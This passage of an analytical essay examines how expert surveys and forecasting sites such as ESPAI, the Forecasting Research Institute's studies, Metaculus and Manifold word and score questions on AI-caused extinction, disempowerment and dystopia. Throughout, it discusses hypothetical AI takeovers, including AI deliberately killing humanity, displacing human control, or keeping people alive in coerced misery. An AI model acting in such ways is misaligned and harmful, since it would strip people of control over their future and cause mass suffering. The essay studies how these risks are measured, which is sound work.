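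### A deliberate breadth

In an FAQ that AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025, Grace concedes that it is unclear what outcomes respondents imagine. The FAQ also explains that the newer questions are so broad because the team cared about scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity", not only those in which every human is dead.

The drawback, as she acknowledges, is that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She thinks there is some evidence that the share is low, including the respondents' written comments. According to a footnote in the AI Impacts FAQ, a number of these comments described outcomes of the "similarly bad or disempowering" kind. Because respondents chose whether to comment, this shows that some had such outcomes in mind but is weak evidence of how many did.

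Grace defends combining the outcomes by arguing that "for many purposes" the distinction between extinction and similarly bad or disempowering outcomes isn't important. But she warns that if many respondents have something other than extinction in mind, a summary such as "risk of extinction" can mislead. It may mislead more than one would expect, because "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

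How good the defence is depends on the survey's purpose, and the FAQ gives two. One is to correct the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. A combined category is good enough for that, because a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of either extinction or a permanent AI tyranny is worried, whichever is more likely. The survey has been most valuable for this purpose.

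The other purpose is to inform policy, on the grounds that policymakers have to act on guesses about the future anyway. The defence of merging the outcomes is much weaker here, because it assumes they are about equally bad. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" does not guarantee this, since respondents who think of severity as lost power will also count the comfortable reserve. A government might reasonably have different priorities depending on whether it learned that most of the 5 percent was for the reserve or for permanent misery.

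"Effectively the end of humanity" also describes that misery poorly, because the continuation of human life is what makes that future so bad. The phrase may fit a humanity without power or prospects, in the sense Grace has in mind, and a reader who cares mainly about human achievement may see little difference between the reserve and an empty planet.

Grace's warning about causes also weighs against the defence. If "extinction" makes people think of a manufactured plague and "disempowerment" makes them think of a slow handover of decisions to machines, a respondent's estimate will depend partly on which half of the phrase they noticed. The three-point effect of mentioning loss of control suggests that such effects occur.

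### How the result became "extinction"

AI Impacts first shortened the phrase. Its 2022 results page put the two questions under the headings "Extinction from AI" and "Extinction from human failure to control AI". Grace and colleagues titled the relevant part of their paper "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and captioned the results as estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. Their abstract uses the more careful phrase "outcomes as bad as human extinction".

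In her 2022 post, Grace described the two added questions as "explicitly" about human extinction, but she called the outcome "x-risk" when reporting one result and "human extinction" when reporting the other. A commenter pointed out that both terms referred to identical wording. At first, the commenter had not been surprised by medians of 10 percent for x-risk and 5 percent for human extinction, because existential risk is the broader category, so the change of terms had made an inconsistency in the answers look sensible.

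When the 2023 results came out, journalists shortened them further. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* leaves out disempowerment in both the headline and the article. Its first sentence gives a 5 percent chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. This combines the cause from the second version of the question, loss of control, with the median from the first. The median for the second version was 10 percent. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) at least keeps the condition that very capable AI gets built, and its text refers to an "extinction-level event", which could leave survivors.

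IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's a Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the phrase in full, and "destroy humanity" is arguably a fairer summary of it than "extinction". However, the article wrongly calls the 5 percent figure a mean. The actual means were about three times as high, at 16.2 percent without a deadline and 14.4 percent with one.

These reports change what the other 95 percent means, though headlines have to be short and none of the reports is a gross distortion. Readers will assume the 95 percent includes every future in which humanity survives, but the researchers' figure should exclude whatever forms of permanent disempowerment each of them counted in the 5 percent.

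### Dietterich's objection

Some AI researchers made the opposite objection, that the survey exaggerated the danger. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support alarming conclusions. He would rather fund careful analysis of each risk and benefit.

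Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about human extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. Grace replied in the same article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

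Dietterich's point about the built-in assumption applies to the five-option question but not to the three disempowerment questions. Those mention only "future AI advances", so a respondent who expects modest advances can write 0. Van Erven's point is a stronger objection to these three questions, although respondents gave higher numbers for the one version that names a mechanism, loss of control, than for the general one. If AI Impacts had been more specific throughout, the results might have looked even more alarming.

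Dietterich's preferred alternative, a careful analysis of each risk, would require listing the possible outcomes and what might lead to each. That list would naturally separate extinction, the comfortable reserve and lasting misery. Someone who considers the survey too gloomy and someone who thinks it omits the worst futures could both ask for this improvement.

### The wording in 2026

Other surveys have since used the phrase. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used it in a survey of the audience at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, presented the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89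 answered the same questions before and after the lecture.

Kestin and Soares asked 89 people the first version of the ESPAI question before and after a talk, with two changes. They told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention, and had them choose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. The median answer moved from the 40 to 60 percent range before the talk to the 60 to 80 percent range afterwards. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median jumped more because it could only move by a whole range. After the talk, 54 people gave the same answer as before, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

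Kestin and Soares note that these numbers apply only to the people who come to an evening lecture with that title. They also caution against comparing the numbers directly with the ESPAI median of 5 percent, because the audience, the added assumption, the answer format and the date all differed.

The setting is a better guide than the score to what respondents understood by "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". An audience that has just heard an argument that everyone will die will presumably think of extinction when it reads the phrase. An audience that has just heard a lecture on AI dictatorships might give the same figure but mean something quite different. The ranges are also too wide to pick up a small probability of lasting misery, since adding 3 points to an estimate of 65 percent would leave the respondent in the same range.

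A month earlier, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk had asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", a shorter wording that omits "similarly" and "severe". The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The organisers had invited people because they work on these risks, so the high numbers are unsurprising. One commentator objected that the guests represented only part of the field.

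Their written comments are more useful than their median because several people explained which outcomes they had counted. One would not call it disempowerment if humans as they exist today were gone but people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. Another took the term to mean that humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. A third put the chance of extinction itself below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment need not make the future bad. A fourth found the term hard to define and wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

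These people study the subject professionally, but they disagreed about what the second half of the question covered. For the third of them, much of the answer may cover futures that are not disasters. ESPAI's word "severe" might have excluded some of those futures, but would not have settled the disagreement about whose values and control matter.

The organisers also asked which risks deserve more resources. The most popular choice was AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, with 43 of the 59 respondents wanting more or much more spent on it. The probability question, read literally, excludes that outcome because some humans would still be in charge.

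## Death counts and life satisfaction in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has based its main questions about AI disasters on death counts. The summit guests, who could not agree on what disempowerment means, would probably have agreed on how to count deaths. In two later studies, the institute also asked how satisfied people would be with their lives.

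The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts on various threats to humanity and 80 were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons, with prizes for good explanations. The institute wanted to see whether the two groups would persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had persuaded the other much.

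In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the institute split existential catastrophe into two types. For "extinction risk", participants gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000. For "catastrophic risk", they gave the probability that AI would kill more than 10 percent of all people within five years. They answered similar questions about other causes, such as nuclear war. The median answers for AI by 2100 were:

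| Event | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 0.38% |

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert estimated a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction from all causes combined. The median superforecaster estimated 9 percent and 1 percent.

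Later events have not settled which group to believe. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts had given it 24.6 percent. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-term risk.

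Many of the arguments for a low extinction estimate were about logistics. Several teams pointed out how hard it would be to kill all but 5,000 people. About 10,000 people live in uncontacted tribes, and an AI system would have little reason to hunt down every small island community. These are good reasons to expect survivors, but they are not evidence about how the survivors would live. Someone could accept all of them, put extinction at 0.38 percent, and still think lasting misery under AI is much more likely.

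### Ten percent of humanity in five years

The institute used the 10 percent threshold again in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that began in 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. With over eight billion people in the world, that means more than 800 million deaths.

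They gave separate answers for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

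Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill 10 percent of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The panel's median expert saw a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

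The median expert also gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was about two-thirds. This share covers only disasters that kill enough people to count as catastrophes. AI's share of all terrible futures may well be higher, because an asteroid or a pandemic seems much less likely than AI to leave people alive in permanent misery.

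### What a death threshold makes clear

With a death threshold, everyone answers the same question, because people who disagree about the value of human survival can still agree on whether 800 million people have died. Ben, who put extinction at 2 percent and lasting mass suffering at 3 percent, would have to answer 2 percent to the XPT's extinction question, and so would Clara. Neither would have to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as "extremely bad", or whether a comfortable reserve is "similarly severe".

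A death threshold also lets researchers compare causes. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave a 4 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 2.13 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and these figures are comparable because the same number of deaths defines both. Other features of a question can still affect the answers, and an experiment in the XPT found that the format in which people write very small probabilities is one of them.

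Counting deaths gives a forecasting question one clear meaning, which is useful even if nobody ever checks the answer. This is a better argument for it than the need to score forecasts. On questions about the years after 2030, the XPT rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, so the institute did not have to wait for the events. That method would work just as well for a question about lasting misery, provided that everyone understood the question in much the same way.

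### A tyranny with few deaths

A regime run by people or machines could take over the world with few deaths, then torture most of humanity forever, using good medical care to keep its victims alive. LEAP's question would then resolve as "no catastrophe" and the XPT's as "no extinction".

Keeping people alive lowers this regime's death count, even though it means they suffer for longer. It also raises life expectancy, so that measure has the same problem. In LEAP's tenth wave, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 79 now. Those 16 extra years would be good in most futures, but under this regime people would spend them being tortured.

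If the takeover kills a billion people before the regime settles in, the catastrophe question resolves as "yes", just as it would after a pandemic that killed a billion people and from which the rest recovered within a generation. The 10 percent threshold excludes small disasters but, like the "extremely bad" option, sets no upper limit on severity. Even the extinction question combines different outcomes, because it treats a population of 4,000 as extinct. Bostrom's miserable remnant in a wrecked ecosystem would count as extinction if it were small enough.

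The five-year window also leaves out slow disasters. An AI system that killed an extra 1 percent of humanity every year for fifty years would kill billions of people without reaching 10 percent in any five-year period. Similarly, a participant in one of the institute's later projects wrote that a practically immortal machine would have no need to hurry and could sterilise humanity slowly.

LEAP's ninth wave included a question about political freedom. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classifies only two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert gives a roughly 25 percent chance that at least four of the ten largest will be authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The forecast is worrying, but an index for classifying today's governments cannot distinguish a repressive state where people would still rather live than die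 from one where they would not. An authoritarian rating in 2040 also would not mean that the regime will last.

Another approach is to add other harms to the death toll. *Prioritizing risks from AI* did this in a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. It defined a catastrophic outcome for its 272 experts as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The last phrase could cover the regime of torture. But any one of the three is enough, so a computer failure that caused more than $100 billion in losses would also count, and the experts' answers do not show how much of the probability comes from intangible impacts.

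### A definition without dystopia

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and a concerned group of 11 domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the members of the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

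The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100 and lasts at least a million years. In such a collapse, either the world's population stays below one million or its economy stays below $1 trillion a year, about 1 percent of its present size. By the end of the project, the median forecast was 20 percent in the concerned group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

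The definition includes two of Ord's three kinds of existential catastrophe but omits the third, dystopia. In a discussion under its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute explained that it had wanted to stay closer to Ord but could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for "unrecoverable dystopia", even after several interviews with experts. Its concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered.

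Nobody will track the world's population for a million years, so the institute can't have wanted only criteria that somebody would apply in practice. Presumably it wanted a description that all the participants would picture in the same way. "Fewer than a million people" easily meets that requirement, unlike "dystopia."

A commenter in the same discussion estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from an AI takeover. They saw no reason for the economy to collapse in a typical takeover and thought it would more likely grow enormously, while whoever was in power would probably keep some humans around. In one of the commenter's scenarios, AI systems have particular desires about existing people, such as a wish to gloat over them, and force people to do things without their consent. This scenario is not an existential catastrophe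 by the institute's definition if at least a million people are alive and the economy is booming.

The omission affected at least one forecast. A concerned participant lowered their probability of existential catastrophe from 65 to 55 percent during the project. They said this was because they now put more weight on futures in which AI takes over but humans do not die out straight away, such as one where an AI preserves people to trade with distant aliens. The participant tentatively gave a takeover without extinction a 10 percent probability. A reader who saw only the fall from 65 to 55 percent could mistake it for growing optimism and would not learn that the participant still expected AI to take over, but with more people left alive.

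### Eleven possible futures

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked both groups about a wider range of outcomes. The survey listed eleven mutually exclusive futures and asked how likely each was by 2100, assuming that nothing other than AI causes extinction first. "Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. Rosenberg and colleagues give these medians:

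| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cuts the population to under half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Wellbeing above 8 out of 10 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Wellbeing between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
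| Wellbeing below 4, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
| Wellbeing below 4, mainly because of AI that nobody directed to do harm | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Other | 4% | 1% |

The four wellbeing options all assume that powerful AI is in use, humanity has not gone extinct, and the population is at least half its 2023 level. The survey's example for the first of the two options below 4 was a global surveillance state. These two options come closer than anything in the XPT to covering very bad futures that people survive.

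The sceptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about these two options. Their medians for wellbeing below 4 were about twice as high, although their median for AI intentionally causing extinction was hundreds of times lower. The sceptics' medians add up to 6.5 percent for low wellbeing and 0.06 percent for the three kinds of extinction, compared with 3 and 15.5 percent for the concerned group. Adding medians gives only a rough total, but the contrast is too large for that to matter. A survey that asked only about extinction would have made the sceptics look almost unworried.

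The reversal arises partly because the outcomes exclude each other, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone has less probability left for futures with survivors. The groups were also very small, and the institute had to discard one sceptic's answers to the wellbeing options because of a mistake in the original wording. With ten sceptics, replacing one or two people could have moved the median noticeably. Still, the sceptics' median for low wellbeing through human misuse was higher than the answers of at least three-quarters of the concerned group.

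### How bad is a score below 4?

A score below 4 is a long way from an outcome worse than extinction. The survey measured wellbeing by the method of the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by how people rate their own lives, on average, from 0 to 10. "Median human wellbeing" meant the score of the middle-ranked country, which for 2020 to 2022 was Bolivia, at 5.684. In the same ranking, Afghanistan scored below 2 and several other countries between 3 and 4. Life in those countries is often very hard, but few people would say it would be better if nobody lived there.

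The two low options therefore cover everything from a world about as dissatisfied as today's unhappiest countries to the regime of torture. A sceptic who answered 4 percent may have been thinking only of the milder end. The wording also didn't require the low score to last, so a bad decade before 2100 could count as much as permanent misery.

Some of the worst futures would not even reach the low options. Because the measure takes the middle country, China and India, which have more than a third of the world's people, count as only two countries out of well over a hundred. Averages within countries can conceal just as much. If a fifth of the people in every country lived at 0 and everyone else at 6, each country would average

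0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.8,

and the world would belong in the "between 4 and 8" option, along with the world of today. More than a billion people would be living at the bottom of the scale.

Other terrible futures would be split among the remaining options. A regime of torture that began by killing most of humanity would count as a fall in population. An AI that killed everyone and then ran simulations full of suffering would count as extinction. So although the survey has eleven options and ESPAI's question has five, none of the eleven is only for outcomes worse than extinction.

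An AI takeover is just as hard to identify from the table. In a separate question, participants gave the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". Some participants pointed out that this need not be bad. A world like the comfortable reserve could fall under wellbeing above 8, where the concerned group put its highest median.

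### Agreement about a cluster

The institute also asked about longer periods, but only for a cluster of bad outcomes taken together: the three kinds of extinction, the fall in population, and the two options with wellbeing below 4.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
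| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from the last row that the groups largely agree about the next thousand years. The concerned group puts the chance of a bad outcome at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. The researchers present this agreement as one of their main results and attribute most of the remaining disagreement to timing, since the concerned group expects trouble this century while the sceptics spread it over the next ten centuries.

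The agreement may result partly from combining the outcomes. The separate medians suggest that, before 2100, nearly all of the sceptics' 7.6 percent is for futures with survivors, while most of the concerned group's 35 percent is probably for extinction. If the sceptics' worries stay the same in later centuries, the two groups are giving similar probabilities to quite different futures, as Anna and Ben did. Alternatively, the sceptics may think extinction becomes much more likely once AI has had a few more centuries to develop. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations because they include no breakdown after 2100.

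The difference could matter for policy. A sceptic who assigns most of their 30 percent to surveillance states and miserable societies might want limits on governments' use of AI, while a concerned participant might care more about research on preventing AI from killing everyone.

### The life evaluation ladder

The institute asked about wellbeing again in LEAP's tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. This time it used the Cantril ladder, the same kind of question that underlies the World Happiness Report. Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll ask people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible life for them, and to say which step they are on. LEAP's respondents forecast the world average, with each country weighted by its population.

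That average was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely moved in over a decade. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. No group's median exceeded 6.1 in any scenario. Yet the same experts expected large material gains from rapid progress, such as economic growth of 5 percent a year in rich countries by 2050, more than double the recent rate.

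Respondents often justified the flat forecast by arguing that the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and recent inflation had hardly changed the world's average life satisfaction, so they saw no reason to expect AI to change it. Others doubted that ordinary people would share in the new wealth, or feared that AI would leave people without a purpose.

A median forecast describes the middle of what people expect, so an unlikely disaster hardly affects it, and these forecasts offer little reassurance that life under AI will be about as good as it is now. For example, a forecaster might be 99 percent sure that average life satisfaction will be 5.5 in 2040 and see a 1 percent chance of a worldwide tyranny in which it is 1. Their median forecast would be 5.5, the same as if they thought the tyranny impossible. Their mean forecast would be 0.99 × 5.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 5.455, which is less than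 a twentieth of a step lower.

The global average can also stay almost level while life becomes unbearable for a great many people. If 1% of people, or over 80 million, fell from 5.44 to the bottom step, the average would drop by about 0.05, and a slight improvement for everyone else would offset that.

The ladder also has no step that marks where life becomes worse than not existing. Step 0 is the worst life that the respondent thinks possible for them. One person may answer 0 and want very much to go on living, while another may answer 2 and wish they had never been born. Someone being tortured cannot answer lower than 0 either, even if their life is much worse than the first person's. A forecast average of 1 would be alarming, but we could not tell from it whether the future was worse than one with no people.

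Forecasts for 2040 also miss most of the harm of a permanent dystopia, because most of it would come later. A regime that begins in 2060 and lasts ten thousand years would not affect them. The ladder also depends on interviewers being able to reach people and on people daring to answer honestly, but a worldwide tyranny might keep Gallup out or force everyone to answer 10.

Finally, the poll interviews only humans, so misery among animals or digital minds need not lower the score at all.

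## Extinction and catastrophe questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus and Manifold are websites where anyone with an account can forecast future events, including human extinction. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities and earn points and medals for accuracy. On Manifold, they bet mana, the site's play money. A "yes" share pays one mana if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 0.69 mana suggests traders as a group think yes is about 69 percent likely.

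Every question has resolution criteria and a closing date. The person who wrote the question usually applies the criteria on Manifold, while only administrators may do so on Metaculus. According to Metaculus' *Question writing*, the administrators reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they consider it important enough. It is much easier to settle a death toll in that time than to judge whether billions of lives are worth living.

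### Extinction by 2100

The question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, written by jzima, opened in November 2017 and closes on 2 January 2100. By November 2025, about 1,700 people had forecast on it, and the community forecast was 1 percent.

A Manifold question about extinction before 2030 takes its definition of a human from a Metaculus question, apparently one by jzima. Under this definition, humans are biological creatures who descend through live births from people alive around 2000, or who could have viable offspring with those people. AI systems and emulated minds don't count. One living human anywhere is enough for a "no", provided the people who run Metaculus know about them.

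A tormented population of eight billion would therefore count as "no", and so would a single tormented survivor. The definition even treats some good futures as worse than these. If everyone chose to become software and lived happily, no biological humans would be left and the answer would be "yes". A commenter on the Manifold question noted that people who had bet on "yes" could then collect their winnings.

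The 1 percent also gives little idea of how much forecasters disagree. In January 2025, the predictions of the 44 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* had a median of 1 percent and a mean of 19.1 percent. If the mean gives everyone equal weight, the higher half of the predictions must have averaged at least 37 percent.

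### The Ragnarök series

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* covers disasters smaller than extinction as well as extinction itself. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post by the person who developed the series in 2018, defines a catastrophe as an event that reduces the human population by at least 10 percent within five years. A near extinction is a catastrophe that also reduces the population by at least 95 percent within 25 years.

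Several of the questions are conditional, so a reader has to multiply the answers. In November 2025 the community put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 35 percent. In June 2026, 468 forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that such a catastrophe, if it happens, will be due to a failure of AI. On the chance that an AI catastrophe will go on to reduce the population by 95 percent or more, 329 Metaculus forecasters said 30 percent. Together these give

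0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 8.8 percent for an AI catastrophe, and

0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 2.6 percent for one that kills nearly everyone.

These figures are rough because different people answered each question and the first answer is older than the other two. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a review of such questions, did the first multiplication with earlier forecasts of 33 and 40 percent and got 13.2 percent. A quarter of forecasters had put the second number, the chance that AI would be to blame, at 15 percent or less, and another quarter had put it at 75 percent or more.

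The difference between the two products, about 6 percentage points, is the probability of an AI catastrophe that leaves more than 5% of humanity alive. It includes outcomes where the survivors rebuild and outcomes where they live in torment forever. None of these figures include torment that begins without mass killing.

### A "positive transition"

Some questions are directly about the quality of the future. Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition...* (2020) is about the arrival of AI far more intelligent than people. The transition counts as positive if the main influence on history operates "under the direction of widely held moral ideals". In April 2025 the question had 415 forecasters and a community forecast of 50.8 percent. It stays open until 2300.

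A future in which humanity is tormented would presumably count as "no", as would extinction or a pleasant world whose rulers ignore everyone else's ideals. But some terrible futures could count as "yes". For example, if most people sincerely believed that digital minds don't matter, a civilisation could follow that ideal while running billions of them in misery.

The Manifold commenter jack used this question and several others from Metaculus to estimate the chance of extinction before 2030. The commenter multiplied four probabilities: 24 percent for superintelligent AI by then, 50 percent for a negative transition, 75 percent for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 95 percent of people, and 40 percent for extinction after losses on that scale. The result was 3.6 percent, which jack considered too low because the events are correlated.

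In this calculation, a negative transition has a 12 percent chance, and extinction accounts for 3.6 percentage points of that. The other 8.4 points are for bad transitions with survivors, and none of the forecasts in the calculation is about how those survivors live.

### Aaronson and Barak's five worlds

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sorts possible futures into five kinds. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) had 230 forecasters in July 2025. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* had 77 traders in December 2025.

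| World | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle: AI doesn't have a huge impact | 11.8% | 10% |
| Futurama: great advances, and civilisation recognisably continues | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia: great harm, but civilisation recognisably continues | 24.7% | 9% |
| Singularia: AI is autonomous and acts like benevolent gods | 20% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse: AI causes extinction "or similar" | 16.5% | 7% |

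A month after the Metaculus figures in the table, Metaculus had 245 forecasters and AI-Dystopia stood at 26.3 percent.

This question sorts bad outcomes by whether civilisation recognisably continues. It looks the most likely to separate extinction from bad survival, since each has its own option, but it would put two futures that are both worse than extinction in different categories. A cruel human dictatorship with recognisable cities, police and prisons belongs in AI-Dystopia. If machines keep humans in cages forever, civilisation has not recognisably continued, and the nearest option is the "or similar" in Paperclipalypse. AI-Dystopia would also include a world where AI has made most people poorer and more closely watched but still glad to be alive.

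Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) points out that forecasters can only distribute probability among outcomes that somebody chose in advance, and presents the Metaculus question as an experiment in forecasting more complicated events. None of the question's five options is specifically for lasting misery, so a forecaster who gives it a 3 percent chance can't record that estimate separately.

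It is also unclear who could settle the question. Metaculus plans to resolve its version in 2050. Manifold's version depends on the opinions of the site's moderators in 2150, and its creator says both dates are too late for anyone betting for profit. The creator of another five-worlds market, Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*, calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". He or she plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide to the right answer, so traders would partly be betting on how they themselves will bet.

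### What the 59.6 percent measures

A Metaculus page for the "AI 2025 Forecasting Survey community" has a much higher figure. In July 2026, the forecast from 29 forecasters was a 59.6 percent chance that the overall impact of HLMI "will be extremely negative for humanity in the long run".

The wording comes from a survey described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people forecast where AI benchmarks, company revenues and similar measures would stand at the end of 2025. The organisers added a few optional background questions, including this one, to find out whether people who saw a high risk from AI forecast better or worse than people who saw a low one. The question was about respondents' outlook and named no event or date that a judge could check.

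The 59.6 percent therefore summarises the beliefs of 29 people on Metaculus. It is not the average answer of the 421 survey respondents, and there is no reason to expect it to represent AI researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the organisers recruited the survey's respondents mainly through posts on X and a newsletter. About 73 percent claimed some experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Respondents as a group also saw a high risk of an AI catastrophe.

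In February 2025, Metaculus also hosted a numeric version of the question for a Harvard student group. One person answered, with a median of 82.5, and the question was later annulled.

Both extinction and a tormented humanity would count towards the 59.6 percent. Unlike the similar option in ESPAI, the wording doesn't mention extinction as an example, so it doesn't steer people towards it. But ESPAI's respondents could put milder disasters under "on balance bad", while the Metaculus forecasters had only yes and no, so some of the 59.6 percent may be for a future that is very unpleasant but much better than nobody existing.

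### Why "yes" doesn't pay

Forecasting sites are supposed to be more reliable than ordinary polls because they reward accuracy. With extinction, the reward fails.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* starts its explanation of scoring with a naive rule, under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. Suppose someone believes that an event has an 80 percent chance and reports *p*. They can expect a score of

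0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*,

which is highest when *p* is 1. They would do best to exaggerate and report 100 percent. A "proper" scoring rule removes this temptation, so that people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. One proper rule uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecaster who believes that extinction has probability *q*, and reports *p*, expects

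*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* equals *q*.

But the first term is the score the forecaster gets if everyone is dead, so a forecaster who cares only about scores they will live to see can ignore it. The second term is highest when *p* is 0, whatever *q* is, so even if such a forecaster thinks extinction is 90 percent likely, they would do best to report the lowest number the site allows.

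A Metaculus user once jokingly recommended this strategy, and a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* worried that forecasters were taking it seriously. Another commenter replied that the gain is tiny for a question about 2100. They estimated a 6 percent chance that Metaculus will still exist then and a 1 percent chance that a given user will be alive, and noted that the user might not care about an old score anyway. The chance that the site exists and the user is alive and still cares would be about 1 in 10,000. This answers the worry about 2100 well, but it also means that hardly anyone has a reason to work hard on the forecast.

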